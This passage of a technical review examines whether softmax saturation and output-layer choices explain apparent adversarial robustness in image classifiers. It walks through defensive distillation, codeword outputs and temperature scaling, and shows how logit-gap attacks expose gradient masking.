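They also computed upper bounds on how steeply each convolutional layer's output can change with its input. With the softmax in place, training with squared error gave bounds up to three times smaller than training with cross-entropy. But a smaller slope only helps if the logit gap doesn't shrink with it, and we can't determine whether it does from bounds on the slope alone.

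Verma and Swami's design has a separate binary classifier for each bit of the code. The third classifier, for example, might be trained to output 1 for cats and 0 for ships. The model picks the class whose codeword is nearest to the classifiers' sigmoid outputs. Each classifier is trained on a different grouping of the classes, which is also meant to make it harder for one perturbation to fool many of them.

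Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious because the model was still nearly 40% accurate at $\epsilon = 0.5$. Since each pixel lies between 0 and 1, changing pixels by up to 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey. All the test images would then be identical, and a ten-class model could classify only about 10% of them correctly. A higher accuracy means that the attack missed adversarial examples that must exist. Verma and Swami had instead cited the fall in accuracy at large $\epsilon$ as evidence that their model was not relying on gradient masking.

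Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to how the program computed the attacker's loss. After the sigmoids, it took a logarithm, applied a softmax and took another logarithm, a sequence that is numerically very unstable. They removed the final sigmoids and the first logarithm, and attacked the differences between class scores directly. Accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.031$, roughly 8/255, fell below 20%. It fell below 5% when they targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, started five times from different random points, and counted a success at any step. The weights were unchanged, so most of the reported 57% accuracy came from how the attack computed its loss through the output layer.

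*Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) also uses codes and claims an improvement of up to 17.4 percentage points over Verma and Swami's model on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues later reduced the older model's accuracy almost to zero, so the comparison is weak evidence of how robust the newer model is.

### Fixed centres in place of a softmax

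Pang and colleagues dropped the softmax because, in their view, it spreads the features of a class too thinly. The features of a well-classified image can keep moving outward and still lower the loss, although batch normalisation stops them from actually going to infinity. A robust classifier, on this view, needs many training examples close together. Their replacement, the Max-Mahalanobis center loss, is simply

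$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert z - \mu_y \rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the feature vector (not the logits, in this formula) and $\mu_y$ is the centre for class $y$. They choose the centres before training so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible.

Part of this diagnosis now looks doubtful, because the softmax doesn't prevent features from clustering. *Neural Collapse by Design* describes a pattern that Papyan and colleagues first reported in 2020. Late in training with cross-entropy, the features of each class shrink towards their own average, and the class averages spread out at equal angles. This is much like the arrangement Pang and colleagues wanted to impose, though standard training doesn't guarantee it.

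On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 8/255, a network trained with the new loss kept 24.8% accuracy under 50 steps of untargeted PGD, compared with 3.6% for ordinary training. Accuracy on clean images was almost equal, at 92.7% and 92.9%. With random centres, accuracy under attack was 18.4%, so the careful spacing accounted for only part of the gain.

Tramèr and colleagues state that Pang and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks, but Pang and colleagues' paper does describe PGD attacks that use its own loss, and one of them produced the 24.8%. Those attacks were too weak to find many of the adversarial examples that existed within the perturbation limit. The new attack takes each wrong class in turn, moves the image's features towards that class's centre, and succeeds if any attempt changes the label. It reduced accuracy to under 0.5% within the same limit.

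Targeting particular classes matters because cross-entropy is also an imperfect guide for an attacker. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example that can be put into numbers. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach only two points. At the first, the true class has a probability of 0.11, one rival has 0.09, and the others have 0.10 each. At the second, the true class has 0.49 and one rival has 0.51. The loss is 2.21 at the first point and 0.71 at the second, so an attacker who maximises the loss chooses the first, where the label is still correct, and misses the second, which is an adversarial example.

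*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for programs that try to break defences without human help, includes both Verma and Swami's codes and Pang and colleagues' loss as test cases.

### Have newer output layers done better?

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) divided the logits by a temperature $T$ during training but not during testing or attacks. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with $T = 100$ and no adversarial training had 95.05% accuracy on clean images and 94.29% under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

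| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

Attacking with the standard softmax probably weakens the gradients, although Xuan and colleagues argue that it avoids this. To get a low loss at $T = 100$, a network needs logit gaps around a hundred times larger than usual. A gap of 5 after dividing by $T$ is a gap of 500 without the division. At that size, the softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient that PGD follows disappears. Defensive distillation, an earlier defence, enlarged logits in much the same way. The jump from 0.56% to 91.09% between $T = 10$ and $T = 30$ also looks more like a numerical threshold than a gradual improvement in the weights.

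C&W uses the logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't stop it, and it cut accuracy at $T = 100$ to 37.32%. Even that figure overestimates robustness. At $T = 10$, C&W left 39.79% accuracy on a network where PGD cut accuracy to almost zero, so this version of C&W must have missed many adversarial examples. An attack that divided the logits by the training temperature again would be a much better test.

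Chou and Chen (2025), in *Contrastive ECOC*, returned to codewords but had the network learn them from the data. On CIFAR-10, their most robust version had 14.51% accuracy under PGD, while the ordinary network had 0%. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), PGD accuracy rose from 7.75% to 35.09%. On a set of German traffic signs, it rose from 1.79% to 12.96%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 57.85%. They tested only FGSM and PGD. Given what happened to the earlier codes, these figures are best treated as upper limits until someone attacks the learned codewords directly.

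*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes a defence against attackers who can see a model's scores but not its weights. The defence multiplies the logits by a random factor, so the attacker gets a noisy estimate of the loss. An adaptive attacker can repeat each query and average the answers. The average is still a poor estimate after 20 repetitions but follows the true loss closely after 100. The defence therefore forces an attacker to make more queries, but a positive factor never changes the order of the logits, so the model has the same adversarial examples as before.

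### Which part of the claim survives strong attacks?

Adversarial training gives a good reason not to blame the softmax for most of the problem, because it can produce considerably more robust weights by changing the training images while keeping the softmax. In tests by Pang and colleagues, a network given standard training with softmax and cross-entropy kept 3.6% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Adversarial training with the same architecture, softmax and loss raised this to between 47.8% and 53.9%, depending on the attack used in training. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes adversarial training as one of the few defences to keep any advantage under adaptive attacks.

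A new loss might still improve adversarial training. When Pang and colleagues combined the two, accuracy at 8/255 rose from 53.9% to 55.0% with one training attack and from 47.8% to 53.5% with the other. At 16/255 the gains were larger, from 21.5% to 27.7% and from 16.0% to 45.1%. But these figures come from the same PGD attacks that had badly overestimated the robustness of the loss on its own. Tramèr and colleagues report that many such combinations are less robust than adversarial training alone, so the gains need to be tested with stronger attacks.

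Squared error also remains a plausible alternative. *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (2020) found its accuracy on clean data as good as cross-entropy's or better in 22 of 28 tasks. In *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove that it keeps the margin above a positive minimum in the "neural tangent kernel" regime, an idealisation in which a very wide network's weights barely move during training. They also report noticeably better robustness in experiments with practical networks. The theorem doesn't cover those networks, though, and given the record of other new losses, the gain should be tested with adaptive attacks before it is accepted.

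The best support for the training claim is mathematical. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with the logistic or exponential loss by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps). It proves that, in certain settings, training leads to a network that small Euclidean perturbations can fool, even though another network of the same kind would classify the same training data robustly. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that the trained network can be fragile in this way and still generalise well.

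The preference for a maximum margin helps in a linear model but causes the fragility here. For a network, "maximum margin" means reaching a given logit gap on every training point with the smallest total weights, which doesn't always put the boundary far from the points in input space. A stronger attack can't overturn these proofs, because they establish fragility, not robustness. But they apply to small networks and particular kinds of data, and they don't show that a different loss would have found the robust network.

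## Why do saturated outputs look robust?

Several output layers in the previous section looked robust because attacks that followed the loss gradient missed adversarial examples within the limit. The formula for that gradient shows how a very confident softmax can cause these misses.

### From the loss back to the pixels

In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}.$$

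Differentiating the last term with respect to $z_k$ gives $e^{z_k}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$, which is just $p_k$. The term $-z_y$ contributes −1 if $k$ is the true class and nothing otherwise. So

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k,$$

where $y_k$ is the one-hot target. With logits of 4, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the three derivatives are −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017. They always add up to zero.

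The chain rule carries this back to the pixels. Because $p_y - 1 = -\sum_{k \neq y} p_k$, we can write the result as

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \, \nabla_x (z_k - z_y).$$

As in the earlier formula for a linear model, each rival class contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability. With two classes, the softmax contributes only a positive factor, which cannot change the sign of any component. FGSM and the usual form of PGD use only those signs, so in exact arithmetic saturation alone would not slow them down. They would take the same step whether the factor was 0.3 or $10^{-30}$.

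With more than two classes, the softmax also affects the gradient's direction. In the example above, the two rival classes have weights in a ratio of 2.7 to 1. If we multiply every logit by ten, the ratio becomes about 22,000 to 1, and the gradient points almost entirely towards the runner-up. That can be a poor direction for an attack if the logit of a lower-ranked class rises faster.

### Where 32-bit arithmetic runs out

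Most neural networks use numbers of 32 bits or fewer. At 32 bits, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the logit gap passes about 17. If the top class is the true class, its term, $p_y - 1$, is then exactly zero.

The rival's term stays nonzero at much larger gaps, because floating-point numbers are more finely spaced near zero. With one rival, its probability is about $e^{-g}$ for a gap of $g$. The smallest positive 32-bit number with full precision is about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, which corresponds to a gap of 87. Smaller "subnormal" numbers, which have fewer digits, extend the range to a gap of about 104, but some hardware replaces them with zero.

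| Logit gap | Computed $p_y - 1$ | Computed probability of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 0 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 60 | 0 | $8.8 \times 10^{-27}$ |
| 95 | 0 | $5.5 \times 10^{-42}$, or 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 |

When the logit gap is between about 17 and 87, the attack's gradient is $p_k \nabla_x z_k$ instead of $p_k \nabla_x (z_k - z_y)$. The step therefore raises the rival's logit but doesn't account for its effect on the true class's logit. This often works anyway. Above a gap of about 87, the rival's term is zero too, so every component of the gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image, and extra PGD steps from the same point don't change it either.

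These limits would explain why accuracy under PGD jumped between $T = 10$ and $T = 30$ in Xuan and colleagues' temperature experiment. Suppose the typical gap after dividing by $T$ was 5. The undivided gap would then be 50 at $T = 10$, where the rival's term is still nonzero, and 150 at $T = 30$, where it rounds to zero. Any typical gap between about 3.5 and 8.7 after dividing by $T$ would give the same pattern.

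Zero gradients can also occur in networks that nobody has tried to defend. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to tell filled from empty bubbles on US ballot papers. The task is easy, so the networks became extremely confident. A ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6 for one image, and the gradient was zero. For a similar-looking image, the logits were 18.5 and −18.1, and the gradient was tiny but usable. A ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled or clearly empty bubbles had a zero gradient at the first PGD step for all 1,000 test images.

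They then attacked each network twice with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One attack raised the cross-entropy loss and the other lowered the logit gap. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

| Model and training data | Attack on | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Logit gap | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
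| ResNet-20, ambiguous marks added | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Logit gap | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, ambiguous marks added | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | Logit gap | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear support vector machine, clear marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 13.8% | 0% |
| | Logit gap | 100% | 100% | 13.8% | 0% |

With a perturbation limit of 255/255, an attacker can replace the image with any other, so no classifier can keep its accuracy against a working attack. One ResNet-20 still had 100% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack, so the attack must have failed.

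The two ResNet-20s also show that a zero gradient doesn't prove a model is fragile. The network trained on clear marks was robust to perturbations of up to 16/255, so the broken attack gave nearly the right figure by accident. The other network had no robustness even at 4/255. The cross-entropy results alone couldn't have distinguished the two networks.

Mahmood and colleagues point out that a random starting point doesn't reliably fix the problem, because the gradient can be zero there too. Higher precision, which they didn't test, would raise the limits. With 64-bit numbers, the top probability rounds to 1 at a gap of about 37, and the rival's term rounds to zero at a gap somewhere between 708 and 745.

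### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence that relied on saturation probably did so unintentionally. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed training a network with a high softmax temperature $T$ and recording its class probabilities for each training image. A second network of the same design then learns from those probabilities at the same temperature, but runs at temperature 1 at test time.

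Softer labels were meant to help the network generalise, because a label of "80% a 7, 20% a 1" carries more information than "7". With these labels, the success rate of the best attacks fell from about 95% to 0.5%.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the change of temperature. As in Xuan and colleagues' experiment, training at a high temperature enlarged the logits. On MNIST, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at $T = 100$. Setting the temperature back to 1 then saturates the softmax.

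Carlini and Wagner fixed this by dividing the logits by $T$ again while computing the attack, which changes no labels. They also made two small changes to an attack by Papernot and colleagues that alters a few pixels at a time. Against a distilled network, the original attack had reached a chosen wrong class for 0.45% of images, while the modified one did so for 96.4% and changed under 5% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

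In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they left the probabilities out altogether. To reach a target class $t$, their attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant $c$ times

$$\max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; 0\right),$$

which is positive until the target's logit is the largest. It succeeded on every image they tried, distilled network or not, under each of three measures of distance.

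Distillation did increase the distance needed to reach a random wrong class. On MNIST, the average Euclidean distance rose from 1.76 for the ordinary network to 2.2 for the distilled one, and on CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.33 to 0.60. Carlini and Wagner describe this as almost no added value, which slightly understates the gain on CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled. Still, both gains fall far short of the near-immunity seen in the first tests. Carlini and Wagner also varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. The older attack had become steadily less successful as the temperature rose, but with the new attack, temperature and distance were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

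An attack that uses the logits can still fail if it uses them badly. One published version of the few-pixel attack uses logits, and it also fails on distilled networks. It gives a rise in an irrelevant logit from −100 to −90 the same weight as the same change in the leading logit. Large logits make this mistake worse. The label depends on the gap between the leading classes, and the new attack followed that gap.

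### Why aiming at a class can be enough

*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* reports that attacks simpler and older than Carlini and Wagner's also defeat distillation if they target a specific wrong class.

This result, from the 2019 paper of that name, follows from $p - y$. When an attacker lowers the loss for a target class $t$, the one-hot vector $y$ has its 1 at $t$. A saturated network gives $t$ a probability of about 0 and its current answer a probability of about 1, so the derivatives with respect to the logits are −1 for the target and +1 for the current answer. The loss therefore has the same gradient as the logit gap between the two classes, and saturation does not shrink it.

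*Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2022) reports attacks on a distilled CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation size of 6/255. An untargeted iterative attack, which accepted any wrong class, succeeded on 15.11% of images, while a targeted one, which had to produce the label "car", succeeded on 73.07%. The untargeted task is easier, so that attack must have been failing to find adversarial examples that existed. On an ordinary network the targeted attack succeeded on 68.16% of images, so distillation gave no protection against it.

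If the program computes the loss directly from the logits, the gradient keeps the −1. If it first computes the target's probability, rounds it to zero and then takes the logarithm, the gradient becomes zero or undefined. This may be why Carlini and Wagner found zero gradients even for targeted attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar numerical problem in Verma and Swami's codeword model.

Carlini and Wagner report a result that doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Distillation still defended against FGSM after they divided the distilled network's logits by $T$. They also attribute this result to *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), and say they can't explain it. Distillation may change the weights in a way that makes a single step less accurate. The stronger attacks still found adversarial examples for every image, so the open question is only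 why a single step works less well.

Papernot and McDaniel revised the defence in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) by adding the first network's uncertainty to the training labels. The distilled network still trains at a temperature of 1 or more, so an attack on the logit gap remains the relevant test.

### Networks trained to saturate

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) deliberately saturated their networks, based on the linear explanation. If adversarial examples arise because units add up many small inputs, a network should be safer when its units behave like switches. They note that real neurons can add only about 10 to 100 inputs linearly before other processes in the cell interfere.

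Their training method adds a penalty that pushes every unit towards a flat part of its activation function. For a sigmoid unit with input $h$, the penalty is its slope, $\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))$. For a ReLU it is $\max(0, h)$, since a ReLU is flat only below zero. They applied the penalty to every layer, including the logits.

On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, an ordinary convolutional network had 5.62% accuracy under FGSM. Adversarial training raised this to 83.83%, and saturation raised it to 98.45%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean digits. Taken at face value, this would have been excellent evidence for the linear explanation, because making the network less linear seemed to remove the problem.

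Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained similar networks and looked at their gradients. In the saturated sigmoid network, over 98% of the gradient's components were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every component was zero, so FGSM hadn't changed them.

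To get a usable gradient, they made the sigmoids slightly less steep, computed the FGSM perturbation on this modified network and applied it to the original one. In the ReLU network, the softmax had saturated instead, so they scaled down the logits.

| Saturated network | Clean digits | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with stabilised gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

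The ReLU result bears more directly on the output layer than the sigmoid result does. Scaling the logits doesn't change any predicted label, so the 90-point drop comes entirely from restoring a gradient that the softmax had hidden. In the sigmoid network, the hidden layers had also saturated, and changing their steepness gives a slightly different classifier, although the attack still worked on the original network.

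Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original code and say only that numerical failure is the likely explanation for the published results. Nayebi and Ganguli also offered a geometric argument, based on their finding that one can move a long way in pixel space while the output probabilities hardly change. But a saturated softmax produces this flatness even if the logits are changing quickly, so the argument doesn't show whether the labels are stable.

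### A squashing function in front of the softmax

Tuna and colleagues knew that distillation fails against targeted attacks, and they changed the output layer to stop those too. They put a sigmoid or tanh between the logits and the softmax, trained it at a temperature of 20 on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, and dropped the temperature at test time. With the sigmoid, each class contributes

$$(p_k - y_k)\;\sigma(z_k)\,(1 - \sigma(z_k))\;\nabla_x z_k$$

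to the gradient. The extra factor is almost zero whenever the sigmoid is near 0 or 1. The −1 that had let targeted attacks through is now multiplied by almost nothing.

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of 6/255, the untargeted iterative attack succeeded on 96.75% of images for an ordinary network and 3.07% for the sigmoid version. The C&W attack's success rate fell from 100% to 3.08%. The sigmoid version classified 82.37% of clean images correctly, compared with 83.95% for the ordinary network.

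Tuna and colleagues say that their method masks the gradients, and they attribute its robustness to this. But the sigmoid and tanh are increasing functions, so for given weights the added layer doesn't change which inputs are adversarial, except for ties caused by rounding. An attacker who knows the weights can take the $z_k$ before the sigmoid or tanh is applied and base the attack on the differences between them.

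The C&W attack is meant to work on logits, but it may have failed here because it used the squashed values instead. Those are the values the softmax receives in this model, so an attack from a standard library would normally treat them as the logits, and differences between them have almost no gradient. If so, the 3.08% is weak evidence about how an attack on the $z_k$ themselves would perform. Distilled networks also looked robust until attacks targeted their logits properly, which suggests that such an attack would do far better here. However, training through a sigmoid also changes the weights, and the size of the improvement can't be predicted from the mechanism alone.

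Tuna and colleagues also tested DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear at each step and moves towards the nearest estimated boundary. It succeeded on only 2.17% of images, and they attribute this low rate to the extra nonlinearity at the output. But DeepFool also needs gradients of the outputs, so vanishing gradients explain the failure just as well. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a more nonlinear output protects a classifier.

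The added sigmoid layer sharply limits confidence. With ten classes, the highest possible confidence comes from feeding the softmax a 1 for the true class and nine 0s, which gives $e/(e+9)$, or about 0.232. Every prediction is therefore "unconfident", however far apart the underlying logits are.

### Signs that the attack is failing

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses "gradient masking" for defences that lack useful gradients, and "obfuscated gradients" for those whose design makes this unavoidable. It distinguishes gradients that are missing or wrong ("shattered") from those that vary at random and those that vanish or explode. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) classifies numerical failures as shattered gradients. Masking can also occur without rounding, as in catastrophic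 overfitting, where the gradient can be computed but points the wrong way.

Several warning signs follow from what a working attack must be able to do. The examples in the table come from the models above.

| Warning sign | Why it points to a failing attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One step does better than many | Small steps should be at least as good as one large one | Sigmoid before softmax, CIFAR-10, 6/255: FGSM succeeds on 4.04%, the iterative attack on 3.07% |
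| A larger limit doesn't help | The larger region contains the smaller one | VGG-16 on ballots: accuracy rises from 0% to 45.3% |
| An unlimited attack doesn't always succeed | The attacker may replace the whole image | ResNet-20 on ballots: 100% accuracy at 255/255 |
| A chosen wrong class is easier to reach than any wrong class | Reaching the chosen class counts for both | Distilled network, CIFAR-10: 73.07% against 15.11% |
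| Attacks without the model's gradients do better | Knowing the weights can only help | Distilled network, MNIST: examples made for another network fool it |

*Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, calls the sign in the last row the primary signature of obfuscated gradients. It argues that its own gradients are sound because direct attacks had a strong effect and transferred examples had none.

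A model can pass these checks and still mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had begun to treat five such signs as a sufficient test for masking, and gives a defence based on random noise as a counterexample. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) suggests treating masking as a matter of degree, and looks for a way to measure it without the slow work of designing a new attack for each defence.

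Saturation also invalidates a popular check, which is to run the attack for more steps and see whether accuracy falls further. When the gradient is exactly zero, extra steps don't change the image, so accuracy stays the same even if adversarial examples remain. People often take little or no drop in accuracy to mean that the attack has already found all the adversarial examples there are.

### Attacks that avoid the softmax

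The simplest remedy is to follow the gradient of the logit gap, which weights the two logits by −1 and +1 however confident the network is. This also helps against ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for their attack on MNIST, and cross-entropy performed worst, although earlier work had recommended it most. Its gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near a clean image and about $2^{-1}$ near the closest adversarial example. A constant $c$ large enough to start the search was therefore about a million times too large by the end, which led to needlessly large perturbations.

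They attribute this to the S-shape of the softmax. Along the line from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit was "mostly linear", with a correlation above 0.9, so its probability follows a logistic curve that is flat at the start. This gives the linear explanation some further support, but it is a weak test, because even $t^2$ has a correlation of 0.97 with $t$ over the range from 0 to 1.

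In 2020 Croce and Hein introduced a loss that also stays the same when all the logits grow together. As Mahmood and colleagues give it, the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. (DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio".) For logits of 4, 1 and 0 it is −0.75, and for 400, 100 and 0 it is still −0.75, whereas the cross-entropy falls from 0.066 to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. With two classes there is no third logit, so Mahmood and colleagues dropped the denominator. Their attack worked without it, as one would expect for a method that uses only the signs of the gradient.

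Transferred examples are made without using the defended model's gradients. Carlini and Wagner attacked an ordinary MNIST network until the target class's logit exceeded all others by a margin $\kappa$, then tested the resulting examples on a distilled network. At $\kappa = 40$, nearly all of them fooled it. A margin of 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks. The distilled network evidently shares the ordinary network's weaknesses, though a larger margin probably requires a larger perturbation.

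Gradient-free attacks are another option, but they can also fail on a saturated model. SPSA, a common choice, estimates the gradient from how the loss changes between nearby points. If the loss rounds to zero at all of them, the estimate is zero too. Gradient-free attacks therefore have to compare logits or use only the predicted labels.

### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes the usual practice as reporting clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, with AutoAttack as a more reliable test. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines complementary attacks and needs no tuning. Many models that had seemed robust did significantly worse against it.

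Researchers often check for gradient masking. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a form of adversarial training, uses AutoAttack and then raises the number of PGD steps and random restarts. Accuracy falls only slightly, and the paper concludes that the gradients are sound. AutoAttack is the stronger evidence, because extra PGD steps don't help when the gradient is zero. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA and finds SPSA weaker for every type of model except one, where it reports masking.

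*Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress an image before classifying it. When random noise replaced the gradient of one defence, the attack did about as well as with the real gradient, so the real gradient had contributed little. Plotting the loss around an image can also expose a problem before anyone designs a special attack. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), the plot for that defence was full of spikes, which would have been strong evidence that its original evaluation was unreliable.

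There is no agreed standard for these tests. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, finds no single procedure that covers fixed, randomised, multimodal and agent-based systems. It also reports that some settings of TRADES, a popular kind of adversarial training, cause masking and inflate the reported robustness, so even defences that train on adversarial examples need checking. A saturated softmax is easy to check for. An evaluator can count how many gradients are exactly zero, as Brendel and Bethge did in 2017 and Mahmood and colleagues did in 2025, and then repeat the attack on the logit gap.

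## Which experiments separate a cause in the logits from one in the probabilities?

An attack on the logit gap can reveal a saturated softmax, but it doesn't show why an ordinary network is fragile. Showing that requires experiments whose results depend on which explanation is right.

If the linear explanation is right, the tangent plane of the logits should predict how large a perturbation is needed to change each image's classification, whatever output function the network uses. A network should also become more robust when its logits change more slowly with the input, relative to the gaps between them.

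The output layer could matter in several ways, and each would produce a different experimental result. If the output function affects only confidence, replacing it will change the confidence of the mistakes but not their number. If training with it makes the learned weights less robust, networks trained with different output functions will differ in robustness even when the attack uses only the logits. If a new output layer only hides the gradient, its advantage will disappear when the attack uses the logits instead of the probabilities.

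### Predicting where the label flips

For a linear model, we can compute exactly how large a perturbation one class needs to overtake another. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, apply the same calculation to deep networks, with gradients in place of the fixed weights. (This is not the 2018 paper on whether adversarial examples are inevitable, which has the same first author.) To first order, class $k$ then catches up at

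$$\epsilon_k = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k \rVert_1},$$

where the double bars with a 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values. The smallest $\epsilon_k$ among the rival classes is the first-order estimate of the perturbation that flips the label.

Suppose the true class leads the runner-up by 3 and the sum is 60, so the estimate for the runner-up is 3/60 = 0.05. If a lower-ranked class trails by 4 but its sum is 100, its estimate is 4/100 = 0.04, so the lower-ranked class is the easier target. As with the linear formula, neither estimate depends on the probabilities or on the overall scale of the logits.

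To test the estimate, we need to know where labels actually flip. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends measuring a "robustness–perturbation curve", the share of images a model still classifies correctly as the allowed perturbation grows. Attacks can only approximate this curve, because finding an adversarial example at one distance doesn't rule out a closer one.

This test is conclusive in only one direction. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation well below the first-order estimate, the linear approximation must be wrong for that image. If attacks succeed only well above the estimate, the logits may curve in a way that makes the image harder to attack, or the attacks may have missed a smaller perturbation that works. Computing the logits at the point where the linear approximation predicts the label will change helps to distinguish these explanations.

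Close agreement would show that gaps and slopes account for the vulnerability over that distance. It wouldn't rule out the softmax as a cause, though, because training through the softmax may have produced those gaps and slopes.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, also describes a guaranteed version of the estimate for Euclidean distance. It replaces the slope at the image with a Lipschitz constant $K$, an upper limit on how fast the logits can change anywhere. The gap can change by at most $\sqrt{2}K$ per unit of distance, so closing a gap of $g$ takes a distance of at least $g/(\sqrt{2}K)$. This distance is usually much smaller than the first-order estimate, because $K$ must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the input space.

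### How accurate is the estimate?

Shafahi and colleagues compared the accuracy their formula predicts with the accuracy they measured under attack.

| Network | Limit | Predicted accuracy | Attack on cross-entropy | Attack on logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.05% | 0.23% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.25% | 95.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.33% | 10.64% |
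| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 54.97% | 56.22% | 55.57% |

The estimate closely matches the two measurements in the last row, which the paper reports elsewhere as FGSM results. FGSM also relies on the tangent plane, so agreement with it is a fairly easy test. Under 20 steps of PGD, the same network's accuracy was only 45.84%. The estimate was therefore about nine points too high, probably because of curvature in the logits.

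On MNIST, the adversarially trained network did far better than predicted, with 93.20% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Unless all the attacks missed adversarial examples, the gap must shrink more slowly than it would along the tangent plane for more than a third of the images. Shafahi and colleagues call the formula a "good ballpark approximation" on MNIST, but that seems too generous because the error is almost 40 points.

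A prediction of 0% is not very informative for ordinary networks, because the perturbation limits are far larger than most images can withstand. But the first row contains a small direct measurement of what the probabilities contribute. Attacking the logits instead of the cross-entropy loss removed almost 7 more points of accuracy from the same network. The weights were identical, so the cross-entropy attack had missed adversarial examples that existed for those images.

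In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) used a version of FGSM that limits Euclidean length. For every MNIST test image, they plotted a first-order estimate of the perturbation size needed to fool the network against the size that actually fooled it. The two agreed closely when the perturbation was small and scattered more as it grew. So the linear account is most accurate for the images that are easiest to fool, as one would expect, since a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances.

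### Changing one suspected cause at a time

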